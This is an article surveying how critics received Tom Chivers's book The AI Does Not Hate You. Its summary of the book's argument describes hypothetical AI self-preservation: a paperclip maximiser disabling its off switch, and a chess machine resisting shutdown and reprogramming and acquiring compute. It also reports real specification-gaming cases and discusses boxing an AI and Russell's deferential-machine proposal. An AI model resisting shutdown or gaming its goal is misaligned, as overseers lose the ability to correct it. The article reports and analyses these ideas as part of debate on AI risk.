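# How critics received Tom Chivers's The AI Does Not Hate You

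## The book and what it argued

*The AI Does Not Hate You* is a popular science book by the British journalist Tom Chivers. Weidenfeld & Nicolson published it in London on 13 June 2019, with the subtitle *Superintelligence, Rationality and the Race to Save the World*. It covers the possibility that a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, and the Rationalists, an internet community that had been discussing that possibility since around 2000. The imprint's parent group, Orion Books, advertised it as a book about AI risk but "more importantly about a community of people". Hachette released the paperback in January 2021 as *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, so reviews under either title concern the same book.

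### Chivers and the Rationalists

Chivers was a science writer with no background in AI research. According to the biography in the German bookseller Schweitzer's listing for the book, he spent seven years at the Telegraph and three at BuzzFeed, went freelance in 2018, and won the Royal Statistical Society's award for statistical excellence in journalism that year. He had reviewed *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the Telegraph, and some Rationalists wrote to him afterwards. In 2016 he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, the community's central figure, for an article on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A literary agent then proposed a book. In its description of the book, the agency, Janklow & Nesbit, promised readers "a very strange and occasionally sinister internet subculture", which is much harsher than what Chivers wrote.

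The Rationalists grew out of transhumanism, an older movement whose members hoped to become immortal or to upload minds onto computers. They met on email lists in the late 1990s, then gathered around a long series of posts that Yudkowsky wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias and on LessWrong, the website he founded in 2009. The posts teach readers to hold beliefs as probabilities, revise them when evidence arrives, and watch for known errors of human judgement. Yudkowsky never attended college. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his writing and counted it as part of his charm.

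Several organisations came out of this circle or overlap with it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety and was previously called the Singularity Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote under the earlier name, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves until they far surpass people. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. Effective altruism (EA) is a neighbouring movement whose followers use evidence and argument to try to find out how to do the most good. Some of them fund malaria prevention, while others fund work on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's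 prospects.

Chivers researched the book mainly by talking to people in person, in the San Francisco Bay Area and elsewhere, and by reading the community's very large body of online writing. Yudkowsky apparently agreed only to answer technical questions by Skype, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Book Review*. In a passage quoted by a reader called Gavin on the book's Goodreads page, *The Rationalists*, a senior Rationalist whom Chivers met in California refused to go on the record. The man feared that wider publicity would make AI risk a subject of endless political quarrels, as had happened to IQ. Chivers nevertheless wrote about these people with open sympathy, and critics later disagreed about how close he was to them.

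### The argument for AI risk

The title comes from Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the Oxford University Press collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that you are made of atoms it may have another use for. Aaronson compares this with how people wiped out woolly mammoths and moas in pursuit of other things.

Chivers set out the reasoning himself in *Maybe the Rationalists are right*, a first-person article in The Irish Times that should not count as a review because he is making his own case. When he told people about the book, he writes, they nodded and mentioned the *Terminator* films, in which a machine becomes conscious and rebels. The people he had interviewed instead feared a machine that does exactly what its makers told it to do.

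Their argument begins with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goal, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal. Having a goal here means only that the machine selects whatever actions best serve it. Chivers's chapter on the thesis is titled "You can be intelligent, and still want to do stupid things". Gavin adds a reason from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. One component searches for good actions and a separate component scores them, so an engineer can change the scoring without making the search less powerful.

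Chivers also interviewed people who rejected this. One AI researcher told him that a world-destroying intelligence was a "silly" premise, "not really in keeping with what 'intelligence' means". The critic Steven Poole (2019) singled out this remark in *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?* If intelligence includes good judgement about what is worth doing, a brilliant paperclip-maker is a contradiction. Yudkowsky uses the word more narrowly, to mean skill in finding means to an end, which does not determine what the end is. When Yudkowsky put the thesis to the economist Bryan Caplan, Caplan (2016) complained about the jargon but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

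The thesis concerns only what is possible, so Chivers next asks what a machine would do in pursuit of its goal, whatever that goal was, and uses chess to explain. A machine built to win chess games wins more of them if it stays plugged in, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. It also has a reason to protect its present goal, because it would win fewer games if someone reprogrammed it to care about Monopoly, and to acquire more computing power, which would help it think about chess. None of this requires a survival instinct or any feeling about people. Yudkowsky uses the term "instrumental convergence" for this tendency of very different final goals to lead to the same intermediate ones.

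The danger arises when the goal is slightly wrong. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his work, and it follows the order to the letter, with disastrous results. The Rationalists' own example is an AI instructed to make paperclips. In Poole's retelling, nobody has told it when to stop, so it converts all the available atoms on Earth into paperclips, including those in people. It has already disabled its off switch, because it can't make paperclips when it is off. A faulty instruction in an ordinary program does limited harm because someone notices and corrects it, but this AI protects its goal by preventing correction, which makes the mistake fatal. The problem of making an AI pursue what people actually want is called alignment.

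The danger would be greater if AI improved quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could redesign itself repeatedly, and Chivers reports Bostrom's view that AI might go from below human ability to far above it in hours or days. The result would be a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. One chapter title refers to having "to get it right first time", and another to the obvious suggestion of keeping the machine in a box.

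As evidence from existing systems, Chivers cites a 2018 paper on programs that researchers had developed by evolutionary methods. One program, meant to win at noughts and crosses, played moves billions of squares away from the board. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent a board that large and crashed, so it won by default. Another, meant to sort lists, deleted them and returned empty lists, which count as sorted. These cases are good evidence that a search process will exploit a loosely written goal, but they are no evidence that a machine would defend such a goal against its makers, a claim for which Chivers relies on the chess reasoning alone.

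### The survey of AI researchers

Chivers is not an AI researcher, so he turns to researchers' opinions to judge how much weight the argument deserves. His figures match those from a poll that the philosopher Vincent Müller ran with Bostrom in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 replies. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought it 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. Then, assuming it would exist at some point, they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

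| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
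| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The 18% is the average probability that researchers gave, not the share of researchers who expect a catastrophe. Every respondent could have answered 18%, or a fifth could have been nearly certain while the rest saw almost no danger; Müller and Bostrom give no measure of spread for this question. Confusing the two figures is a common mistake. The security company Sophos made it in the headline of a 2015 article, *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat*. Gavin attributes it to Chivers too, writing that in the book's closing estimate, 17% of researchers expect a highly negative outcome, and that this leads to a 14% chance of catastrophe. Chivers gets it right in the Irish Times, at least, where he says researchers thought "on average" that the chance was about 15 to 20 per cent.

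Chivers is less precise on two other points there. He attaches the date 2075 to superintelligent AI, but it was the respondents' median estimate of when there would be a 90% chance of machines with roughly human ability. That median excludes 28 people who answered "never" at that level of confidence, and counting them would make it later. He also speaks of a catastrophe in his children's lifetime, but the question had no time limit and was conditional on the machines arriving. The poll also gives little support to a jump to superintelligence within days. The median respondent saw a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machines and a 75% chance within thirty.

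Two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and these people were much more worried than the other respondents. Astral Codex Ten (2021), a blog by the Rationalist writer Scott Alexander, puts the figure at around 20% for philosophers and other speculative thinkers and around 7% for ordinary technical researchers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom said that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not to make well-founded predictions.

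Chivers's argument withstands much of this because it needs only a rough estimate. He writes that even if the researchers are wrong by a factor of ten, the chance is still 1% or 2%, compared with about 0.5% that his children will die in a road accident, which he worries about a great deal. Even a tenth of the most cited authors' 8% would be higher than the road figure. The comparison is rough, since the road figure is a lifetime risk and the other is a conditional risk with no end date, and it fails if opinions of this kind carry no information. The researcher Émile Torres raises that objection in OODA Loop's report on a later survey, which put the chance of extinction at 5%, saying that such polls "don't have a good track record".

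### The rest of the book

The case for AI risk fills most of the first 116 pages. According to the table of contents at Barnes & Noble, the next three parts, about 65 pages, explain the Rationalists' ideas about reasoning. They begin with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, followed by seven chapters on biases and then habits such as noticing one's own confusion and admitting error. Part 6 covers LessWrong's decline as its writers left for their own blogs, and describes the community offline. Part 8 is on effective altruism.

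Part 7, "Dark Sides", comes between them and has four chapters over thirty pages. The longest, "Are they a cult?", discusses that accusation against the community, including one interviewee's claim that it is a sex cult. Many members are polyamorous, meaning they have several partners with everyone's knowledge. A three-page chapter, "You can't psychoanalyse your way to the truth", follows. The chapter on feminism covers a comment Aaronson left on his own blog in 2014 about his fear of women as a young man, the angry response from some feminist bloggers, and Alexander's long defence of him. According to a commenter in Ruby's *Discussion thread* on LessWrong, it also covers the shortage of female programmers and James Damore, whom Google dismissed over a memo on that subject. The last chapter is about the neoreactionaries, an anti-democratic movement. Some of its writers found readers and opponents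 on the Rationalists' sites.

### Chivers's children and his conclusion

Chivers tells a personal story alongside the argument. Early in Chivers's research, Paul Crowley, a Google engineer and Rationalist who had befriended him, told him, "I don't expect your children to die of old age". Chivers used the sentence as the title of his introduction. Crowley thought that advanced AI might kill the children or make them immortal. Chivers could not fault the reasoning, but he could not believe it either.

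He took this conflict to CFAR, where he tried an exercise called internal double crux. A person who holds two conflicting beliefs speaks for each in turn, as if two people were arguing, until the source of the conflict is clear. The software developer Peter McCluskey (2019), in *Book review*, quotes Chivers's warning that it "all sounds a bit mystical and self-helpy", which Chivers immediately follows with a denial that it is.

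In the exercise, Chivers weighed the arguments that superintelligent machines are dangerous against his instinctive "yuck". Gavin's review reproduces what came next. Chivers pictured a future under climate change, with different coastlines, worse storms and famines in places he does not visit, in which his children would still have jobs and lives much like his. He could advise them about that world, but not about one with superintelligent machines, because he did not know whether their lives there would be recognisably human. "I'm scared for my children," he said, and then apologised because he was crying. He realised through the exercise that his resistance had come from fear, which he had been treating as an objection, though he had found no new reason to think the machines dangerous.

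In April 2019, two months before publication, Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's economics blog, Marginal Revolution, published an excerpt from the book that gave Chivers's conclusions. He does not think that AI will definitely destroy humanity, but he does not think it so unlikely that "we can ignore it" either. The excerpt's best-known phrase, "a small but non-negligible probability", refers to the chance that people will one day look back and conclude that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the members of an obscure email list saved the world, which is narrower than the danger itself. Chivers credits them with making AI risk a subject for "sensible, grown-up people". He adds that if his children do escape death from old age in the good way, the Rationalists might plausibly be the reason.

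## Reviews in the press, June to December 2019

Months before his book was published, Chivers worried on the British opinion site UnHerd that the public would discount AI risk because it sounds weird and because those who discuss it "are easy to dismiss as weird". He added that they are weird, and recommended his book to anyone curious about them. Its working title was *The Rationalists: AI and the geeks who want to save the world*. Robyn Mak and Steven Poole, who wrote the most detailed of the reviews that survive in full, both found the rationalist community odd, but neither dismissed AI risk for that reason.

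### The summer reviews

Mak reviewed the book in June for Reuters Breakingviews, a financial commentary service. Mak, in *Why an AI apocalypse could happen*, calls it "fascinating" and "meticulously researched", and points out that the Rationalists are not just online nerds but include Silicon Valley executives, engineers, economists and other academics. Mak introduces Yudkowsky in words taken from the book, "strange, irascible and brilliant", and quotes Chivers as writing that he would answer only technical questions, by email. (Aaronson remembered it as Skype.)

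Mak has reservations about how much space the book gives the community. Chivers spends a chapter on whether the Rationalists are a sex cult and decides that they are not. Mak lists this among the book's "bizarre discussions", along with the movement's schisms, its "ties to the alt-right" and its views on feminism. The chapter is a diversion if the Rationalists are, as Mak defines them, "a loose community dedicated to AI safety". But they also set out to reason better than other people, and how they live is some evidence of whether they succeed.

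Mak's review accepts almost all of the argument about AI that Chivers presents. As evidence that machines might race past people, Mak cites AlphaGo, which took about a year to go from amateur level to beating the world's top player, and its successor AlphaGo Zero, which did the same within days. Mak connects this with the "singularity", the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. The example is weaker than it appears, because AlphaGo Zero improved by playing against itself, using a learning method that DeepMind's engineers had written and that it could not alter, whereas the singularity requires a machine that redesigns itself. Mak also writes that the paperclip machine's end goal "eventually becomes" a solar system of paperclips and paperclip factories. In Chivers's account, the goal never changes, and the machine ruins the solar system by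 pursuing it.

Mak complains mainly that the book is "frustratingly light" on what anyone is doing about the danger, though Mak allows that the answer is probably "not much". Chivers mentions some training of engineers, some research funding and a few organisations, including MIRI, OpenAI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Governments and companies such as Google and SoftBank hardly appear. Yet SoftBank and its Saudi-backed Vision Fund were putting tens of billions of dollars into robotics, semiconductors and autonomous driving, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, wanted to bring about the singularity.

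Mak concludes that AI needs regulation because of its effects on the military, surveillance and society, even if policymakers find an apocalypse too far-fetched. That is reasonable, but it no longer depends on Chivers's argument. Someone who thought the paperclip machine was nonsense could agree with Mak, and rules on surveillance would do little about a machine that disables its own off switch.

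On 26 July the Anglican weekly Church Times published an unsigned editorial, *Mind of its own* (2019), that took the book as its starting point. The editorial never mentions the Rationalists. It identifies Yudkowsky only as the founder of MIRI and Crowley only as a Google engineer, and it calls Crowley's remark about Chivers's children "an extraordinary prophecy". The editorial therefore presented the warning as the opinion of people who work with computers, without the oddness that Chivers had worried about.

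Mak and the Church Times editorial writer both misreported the survey of AI researchers. Mak wrote that 18 per cent of respondents believed human extinction would follow human-level machines, and the editorial writer put the share at "about one fifth". Both figures apparently come from Müller and Bostrom's poll, where 18 per cent was an average probability, not a share of researchers, and applied to "existential catastrophe", which is broader than extinction. The editorial writer also said that researchers expect such machines within 50 years, omitting the probability attached to that date, which Mak included.

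The editorial writer begins with everyday worries, that satnavs may make drivers "simpler" and that pupils may download finished essays generated by a computer. The writer also mentions benefits, namely roads that regulate speed to reduce pollution, and earthquake warnings. "The lack of a coherent ethical framework" troubles the writer most, for a reason taken from Chivers. The brooms in *Fantasia* suggest what might go wrong if a programmer overlooks even one eventuality, and programmers design AI for complicated situations, where the unforeseen happens most.

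An ethical framework doesn't quite solve the problem Mickey Mouse had. He meant no harm but failed to give an instruction that covered everything, and even a programmer with excellent ethics would have the same difficulty. The editorial also borrows the Bishop of Oxford's description of AI as a mirror, which implies that people should not expect more of AI than of themselves. Chivers's view was closer to the opposite. According to the summary by his agents, Janklow & Nesbit, people mistakenly picture AI in their own likeness, when an artificial mind need not resemble theirs at all. The editorial ends with the question of where, among all the terabytes, "grace might be found".

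Ajit Balakrishnan's *Saving the world from AI?* appeared in the Indian daily Business Standard in August, and only its opening is outside the paywall. Balakrishnan recommends the book to people who wake at night worrying about "red-eyed robot humanoids", the film image Chivers was trying to replace. He presents the Rationalists as an American group with a mission to save mankind from the wrong kind of AI, led by Yudkowsky, whom he describes with the same three adjectives as Mak. The subheading advertises a tour of their "contemporary method of opinion-formation", which neither Mak nor Poole discusses, though Chivers devoted about 65 pages to it. In the opening, Balakrishnan does not say whether the danger is real.

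### Steven Poole in the Spectator

Poole's review of 26 October also covers *Human Compatible*, by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, and gives Chivers less space. Poole starts out sceptical. He sees the second or third AI "hype-bubble" since the 1960s, and says the best systems can do little more than beat people at chess and roughly match them at analysing some medical scans. He undersold the field even in 2019, since AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol three years earlier at Go, a game much harder for computers than chess. Poole also recalls the recent news that thousands of people had been secretly checking recordings from "intelligent assistants". He still grants that some brilliant people are very worried, and names Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark.

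Poole calls Chivers's account "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled". He doesn't explain "dishevelled", but it suits a book that moves from paperclips to Bayes' theorem to polyamory, and Mak had also complained that it meandered. Poole then asks whether the Rationalists are "just another millenarian movement of tech-inflected eschatology", meaning another group that expects technology to end the world, or a "sex cult", as a sceptic in the book alleges. The Rationalists had their own answers, but Poole thinks the question can stay open. A big asteroid is unlikely to hit the Earth, but people should still take the possibility seriously because it could cause extinction. He thinks the same may be true of AI, even if the people warning about it are cultists.

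The principle is that the seriousness of a danger depends on how probable it is and how much it would destroy, not on the character of the people warning about it. This works as a reply to ridicule. But astronomers can estimate the asteroid risk from old craters and the orbits of the objects they track, so nobody has to trust an asteroid enthusiast. AI had no such record, so the probability had to come from reasoning and opinion polls. The Rationalists and their allies had done much of the reasoning, and Bostrom had helped to run the poll. If they really were a cult, a sensible reader would lower the estimate, perhaps by a lot.

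Chivers's version of the argument includes a step that Poole's lacks, the claim that the danger is too likely to ignore. He makes this claim in the passage on Marginal Revolution, and elsewhere he supports it with the survey, discounted by a factor of ten. Poole gives no figure, and in a later Spectator article, *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, he calls it "pseudo-scientific" to state one's belief in an AI catastrophe as a number. The asteroid comparison needs at least a rough number, since plenty of imaginable disasters would also be total and almost nobody prepares for them.

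Poole allows that the cult question might not matter, then treats it as settled in the next sentence, which begins "Not among the cultists is Stuart Russell". The line is a joke, but it fits the rest of the review. Poole does not reject the risk on account of the community's reputation, though that reputation seems to influence whom he would rather hear about the risk from.

Poole finds Russell's book "more nutritiously reasoned and orderly", and credits Russell with wide reading in literature and philosophy and with being funnier than the average Silicon Valley guru. He says much of the book explains how hard true AI will be to build, which Russell guesses might take around 80 years. Poole tells the paperclip story as part of Russell's case, although Bostrom and the Rationalists had been telling it for years and Chivers's book includes it too. Like Chivers, he concludes from it that nobody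 can specify a goal fully enough to rule out catastrophic misunderstanding. Poole accepts the Rationalists' central argument, but praises it as presented by Russell, a professor.

Russell does add a remedy, which Mak had found lacking in Chivers. He would build machines without fixed goals, which would start out unsure of what people want and learn it by observing people's preferences. A small calculation shows why such a machine might leave its off switch alone. Suppose it thinks a plan is equally likely to gain its owner 10 points or lose its owner 6. If it acts at once, the average result is a gain of 2. If it first gives the owner a chance to switch it off, the owner will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, and the average rises to 5. The machine does better by deferring, which is the reverse of the paperclip-maker's reasoning. The result depends on the owner judging correctly and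 on the machine remaining unsure, since a machine certain that its plan was good would gain nothing by waiting. Poole objects that some people have evil preferences, but thinks the proposal "sounds like a start".

Poole's last paragraph returns to Chivers, starting with a Berkeley robot that has been folding towels since 2011. It then cites the researcher who told Chivers that a world-destroying intelligence was a silly idea, at odds with the meaning of "intelligence". Although Poole opened his review by discussing hype, he seems unconvinced. He replies "Hmmm" and invites readers to look out of the window and see how the only known intelligence able to alter the world is doing so far.

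This is a good answer to an argument from definition. Human beings are intelligent in any ordinary sense and are doing the world a great deal of harm, so intelligence does not by definition make something safe. The human example is weaker evidence about machines, because people do much of their damage through greed and quarrels that a machine might not share. The researcher could also reply that the harm comes from a lack of intelligence. Poole said something close to that near the start of the review, where he blamed the obvious threats facing the world on "natural stupidity". Still, he ends the review on the side of the people he had just called cultists, arguing against a sceptic he knew about only from Chivers's interview.

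### Russell's book and the year-end lists

Russell's *Human Compatible* was popular with other editors that autumn. John Naughton reviewed it for the Literary Review in October. In the Church Times of 29 November, four months after the editorial on Chivers, Vernon (2019) told readers who wanted an explanation of how AI will change the future that "this is the book to choose", and described Russell as "a recognised expert in the field". No Guardian review of Chivers has been found, though one may exist. Ian Sample chose Russell's book for the Guardian's list of the year's best science books.

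The preference for Russell's book may not reflect a low opinion of the Rationalists. Russell wrote as a scientist about a problem and a possible solution, while Chivers wrote as a reporter about the people who had worried about it first. A reader who wants the technical argument has good reason to prefer Russell. Only Poole connects the preference with the Rationalists' reputation, and even he gives Russell's clarity and learning as his reasons.

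Chivers's book made one list of the year's best books. His agents, Janklow & Nesbit, announced this in *Tom Chivers in Sunday Times Best Books of the Year*. The headline names the Sunday Times, but the text names its sister paper, The Times. The author biography on the second-hand bookseller Wob's page also names The Times, which is probably right. The agents quote one line from the selection, about the "utopias and dystopias" that an artificially intelligent future implies, followed by a gloss on the title: "you are irrelevant to it". The gloss is slightly off, since Yudkowsky's point was that the AI has a use for your atoms.

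### Extracts and endorsements

The reviews in The Times and the Times Literary Supplement (TLS) are known only from extracts chosen by the publisher, Orion Books. Orion credits The Times with "An intellectual history of our times". On Wob's page the same line begins with an ellipsis and has "an" in square brackets, so the publisher cut it from a longer sentence and supplied the article. The missing words could have been favourable or unfavourable. The TLS extract is longer and has two cuts. The reviewer calls the book "informative", finds Chivers moving on his fears about the future, and singles out as "a resonant moment" the scene in which he tells the head of CFAR that he is scared for his children. The reviewer also writes that Chivers "follows a formula" from the journalists who covered Silicon Valley for *Wired* in the 1990s, which might well have been a criticism in context. Neither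 extract contains an opinion on whether AI is dangerous. Orion also quotes one word from The Big Issue, "Excellent".

Publishers pick such lines to sell books and leave out the reservations. A publisher could have quoted Poole as finding the book "pleasantly journalistic" and Mak as finding it "fascinating" without revealing that Poole also thought it dishevelled and Mak thought it frustratingly light. The Times and TLS reviews may or may not have included similar complaints.

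The same page carries endorsements by individuals, which differ from reviews because publishers usually ask for them before a book comes out and anyone who dislikes the book can decline. The agents had compared the book to the journalist Jon Ronson's work when they pitched it. Ronson found it "fascinating and delightfully written" and said its subjects "may not, or may" transform humanity. The mathematician Hannah Fry called it "persuasive". The physicist Helen Czerski was more interested in the community, and thought that nobody could examine the Rationalists without examining themselves as well. Ian Dunt, a political journalist, found the tone so calming that for whole minutes he thought things might be OK, while the editorial writer at the Church Times had found Chivers's material "chilling". The only endorser who worked on AI was Raia Hadsell, a research director at DeepMind. Orion quotes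 her as saying "Brilliant", which could refer to the reporting, the argument or both.

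## Reviews by Rationalists and people close to them

The publisher, Orion, chose the people it quoted, whereas LessWrong readers commented on their own initiative, and many of them had been suspicious of the book. In the site's discussion thread, one member was "somewhat impressed by how it came out" and credited Chivers with taking the AI arguments seriously and avoiding "lazy potshots against nerds". Gavin, writing on Goodreads two weeks after publication, had feared that the book would remark on people's looks, but found that it didn't. Chivers also gave no space to an internet forum that exists to ridicule the Rationalists.

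Several readers wanted to give the book to their families. One member of the thread recommended it to their parents, having found it hard to explain everything to them since leaving a job in industry. They also read a sentence about Rationalists and small talk aloud in the office, where everyone thought it fitted. Aaronson had heard of Rationalists giving copies to relatives to explain how they spend their lives. People rarely do this with a portrait they think is unfair, so the habit shows that these readers were comfortable with Chivers's account. It doesn't show that the account was accurate, because people might also share a flattering portrait.

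The main regret in the thread was about LessWrong. Chivers writes that the community no longer has a central hub, but a member of the team that revived the site pointed out that they had announced the revival in June 2017, and the book mentions events as late as early 2018. The commenter didn't blame him much, since the revival's success might not have been obvious at the time, the people he met might not have mentioned it, and his statement was "still somewhat true". Someone also noticed that he had written "UCLA" instead of Berkeley.

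### The chapters on cults, feminism and neoreaction

When a reader asked about Part 7, "Dark Sides", a commenter with responsibility for the LessWrong brand called it "well-done, overall". The commenter thought Chivers had sensibly discussed whether the Rationalists were a cult before concluding that they weren't, and had handled some community gossip fairly, without naming the people involved. The one complaint was that he attached LessWrong's name to a piece of gossip and to the unkind comments about it, which people had posted on Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. The commenter mostly blamed one of Chivers's interviewees for this.

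Dan Elton, who attends LessWrong meetups, explains on Goodreads how Chivers answers the cult charge. Chivers borrows Alexander's idea of the "noncentral fallacy", which means condemning something with a word that technically fits, even though the usual reasons for disliking things of that kind don't apply. Another Goodreads reader, Ziqin Ng, gives the example of Martin Luther King. King was a criminal because he broke the law in protesting against segregation, but people think badly of criminals because they are greedy and prey on the innocent, and King was not like that. In the same way, a group could have a revered founder and expect the end of the world without cutting its members off from their families or punishing them for leaving.

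The reply is logically sound, but it makes the dispute depend on the factual question of how the community treats people. As evidence, Aaronson writes that anyone can turn up to a meetup and leave when bored, and that Alexander, with his "constant equivocations and doubts", must be the "least culty cult leader in human history". That may well be true of the blog and the meetups, but it is weaker evidence about the group houses where some Rationalists live, because moving out of a home is harder than skipping a meetup.

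The chapters on feminism and neoreaction are six and five pages long. The LessWrong commenter says that in both, Chivers tells readers who have heard bad rumours that the truth is more nuanced, and gives "the sort of defense that Scott Alexander would give". The commenter meant this kindly, but a hostile reviewer could have said the same as a criticism, because Alexander was involved in the dispute over feminism. Chivers presents Alexander's explanation that there are few female programmers because men and women differ in their interests. One Goodreads reader complained in December 2019 that Chivers was trying to normalise sexism in the community, and objected especially to his mild view of James Damore's memo.

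On neoreaction, Chivers argues that a community willing to discuss any idea civilly will attract people whom nobody else will talk to. Aaronson says that mainstream sites banned misogynists and white nationalists at once, while the Rationalists debated them politely, so these people gathered on the Rationalists' forums and damaged the community's reputation. He thinks this is hard to fix because the Rationalists' purpose is to debate ideas on their merits.

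Gavin supposes that LessWrong has 100,000 visitors a month, that 1% of them are sociopaths, and that 1% of visitors ever comment. The site would then have 1,000 sociopathic visitors and ten sociopathic commenters, even if it attracted no more than its share. Gavin concludes that the community's dark side is the same as the world's. This is a fair reason not to judge a large group by its worst members, but Gavin assumes that bad actors were no more common on LessWrong than elsewhere, which is probably wrong if Chivers and Aaronson are right about why the extremists came.

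### David Wood and Scott Aaronson

The futurist David Wood (2019) reviewed the book on his blog on 24 June, in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*. He called Chivers's account of the community "friendly, fair-minded, and (occasionally) critical". Wood already shared the worry about superintelligence and quoted Yudkowsky in his talks. He knew about half the material well and found perhaps a fifth of it new. He did not change his mind about anything, but he wanted to learn more about CFAR's courses.

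Wood is more interested in the book's effect on other people. He complains that critics of the AI argument also attack those who make it, calling them egotistical or pointing out that they are only philosophers, physicists or business people. He recommends the book to anyone who has heard of the Rationalists and doesn't know what to think, and adds that it's "no bad thing" if such readers end up more worried than before.

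Some readers on Goodreads were less persuaded. Andrii Zakharov, who already knew the ideas, said the book had not changed his beliefs at all. Jacob Aron thought it "fantastic" but still put AI very low on his list of worries, and said Chivers had nudged him only slightly. A reader called Ostap had thought the Rationalists feared a machine with free will. Ostap learned from Chivers that they feared one that follows its instructions too exactly, and found this even more far-fetched.

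Aaronson's review of 6 October is the warmest. He calls the book "a triumph", mainly because Chivers assesses ideas "on a scale from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive". He thinks Chivers's training in philosophy helped, and admires him for wanting to repeat a complicated argument correctly before attacking it. Aaronson does not claim the argument succeeds. He had long thought paperclip machines distracted people from climate change, and he still didn't know whether AI would threaten civilisation in his lifetime or even within 500 years.

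Aaronson expected critics to say that Chivers understood and endorsed so much that he must be "a closet rationalist himself". He replies that Chivers treats the Rationalists as very clever, unusual people who may have something to teach, "rather than as monkeys in a zoo", and that Chivers keeps challenging them with objections that would refute their worldview if correct.

Aaronson was not the best person to judge this, because the book portrays him as someone who was wronged. Chivers calls his 2014 comment "thoughtful and rather sweet", and finds it weird that feminist bloggers attacked it. Aaronson quotes the passage at length, then lists four reasons he has grown closer to the Rationalists. The first is that the affair showed him who his friends were. The others are progress in machine learning, Alexander's writing, and some research papers on AI risk that he found interesting.

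A commenter, Matthew Green, objected to this list. He wrote that being hurt by outsiders and liking someone's blog were good reasons to join a social club, but that he would expect more substantial reasons for joining an intellectual movement. On AI, the movement's central issue, he said Aaronson had offered little more than that it might not be totally wrong. Aaronson answered that the movement was a social club with no creed, and that he could not remember AI risk ever coming up at the LessWrong meetups he had attended in Austin.

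Green had a point about two of the four reasons, but the other two do concern AI. Aaronson had also said that he could learn nothing from the 2014 affair about how likely a dangerous machine was. His gratitude affects his assurance that Chivers kept a proper distance more than it affects his views on AI, because Chivers needed distance most in the chapter where he was defending Aaronson. Green then quoted a female colleague who said that seeing her male friends join the community one by one was "like watching the stars go out". Aaronson asked whether the meetups took up so much of the men's time, and whether she had tried going to one. He seems not to have considered that she might have thought the men had changed.

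Another commenter corrected Aaronson for crediting MIRI with publishing papers. In November 2018, MIRI had decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Aaronson rewrote the sentence to refer to AI-risk research in general. The commenter believed that the community had become less like a cult, but that MIRI remained "very much a Yudkowsky-flavored project". Its secrecy left outsiders with little to judge it by. In February 2021, a sympathetic Goodreads reader asked what MIRI had produced and what other scientists thought of it, and said that Chivers had not answered.

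Most of the long discussion under the review was about AI. The first commenter rejected the paperclip story as a prediction but liked it as a description of the present. The commenter's example was YouTube's recommendation program, which engineers had tuned to increase viewing time. It had pushed conspiracy videos because the few people who get hooked on them watch so many. James Cross, another commenter, doubted that a machine without real desires could be a threat in itself. Aaronson answered with Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without desiring anything. This is a good reply to the point about desires, but Stuxnet did what its makers intended, so it isn't evidence that a machine would turn on its makers. Cross accepted the reply and ranked AI below nuclear weapons and other dangers that people create.

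### Peter McCluskey's corrections

The most detailed criticism came from McCluskey, who had been connected with the movement since before it separated from transhumanism and knew many of the people in the book. He published his review on his blog on 24 October, and it appeared on Goodreads two days later. He usually avoids books by science writers, but found that Chivers had read a great deal and kept to what he understood. McCluskey often thought a passage "close, but not quite right", though he usually blamed the Rationalists for explaining themselves badly.

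McCluskey's first correction concerns CFAR. Chivers ends his chapters on biases with the most important one, which is that knowing about biases can make people more biased, presumably because it gives them new ways to dismiss other people's arguments. McCluskey thinks Chivers then drops the problem. If reading about biases doesn't cure them, people need something else that does, and CFAR teaches techniques that people practise for that purpose. Chivers describes one of these, internal double crux, much later in the book and never connects it with the earlier chapters. McCluskey calls the description "really great" but says it covers "maybe 3%" of what CFAR teaches, and compares Chivers to a blind man describing the upper half of an elephant's trunk.

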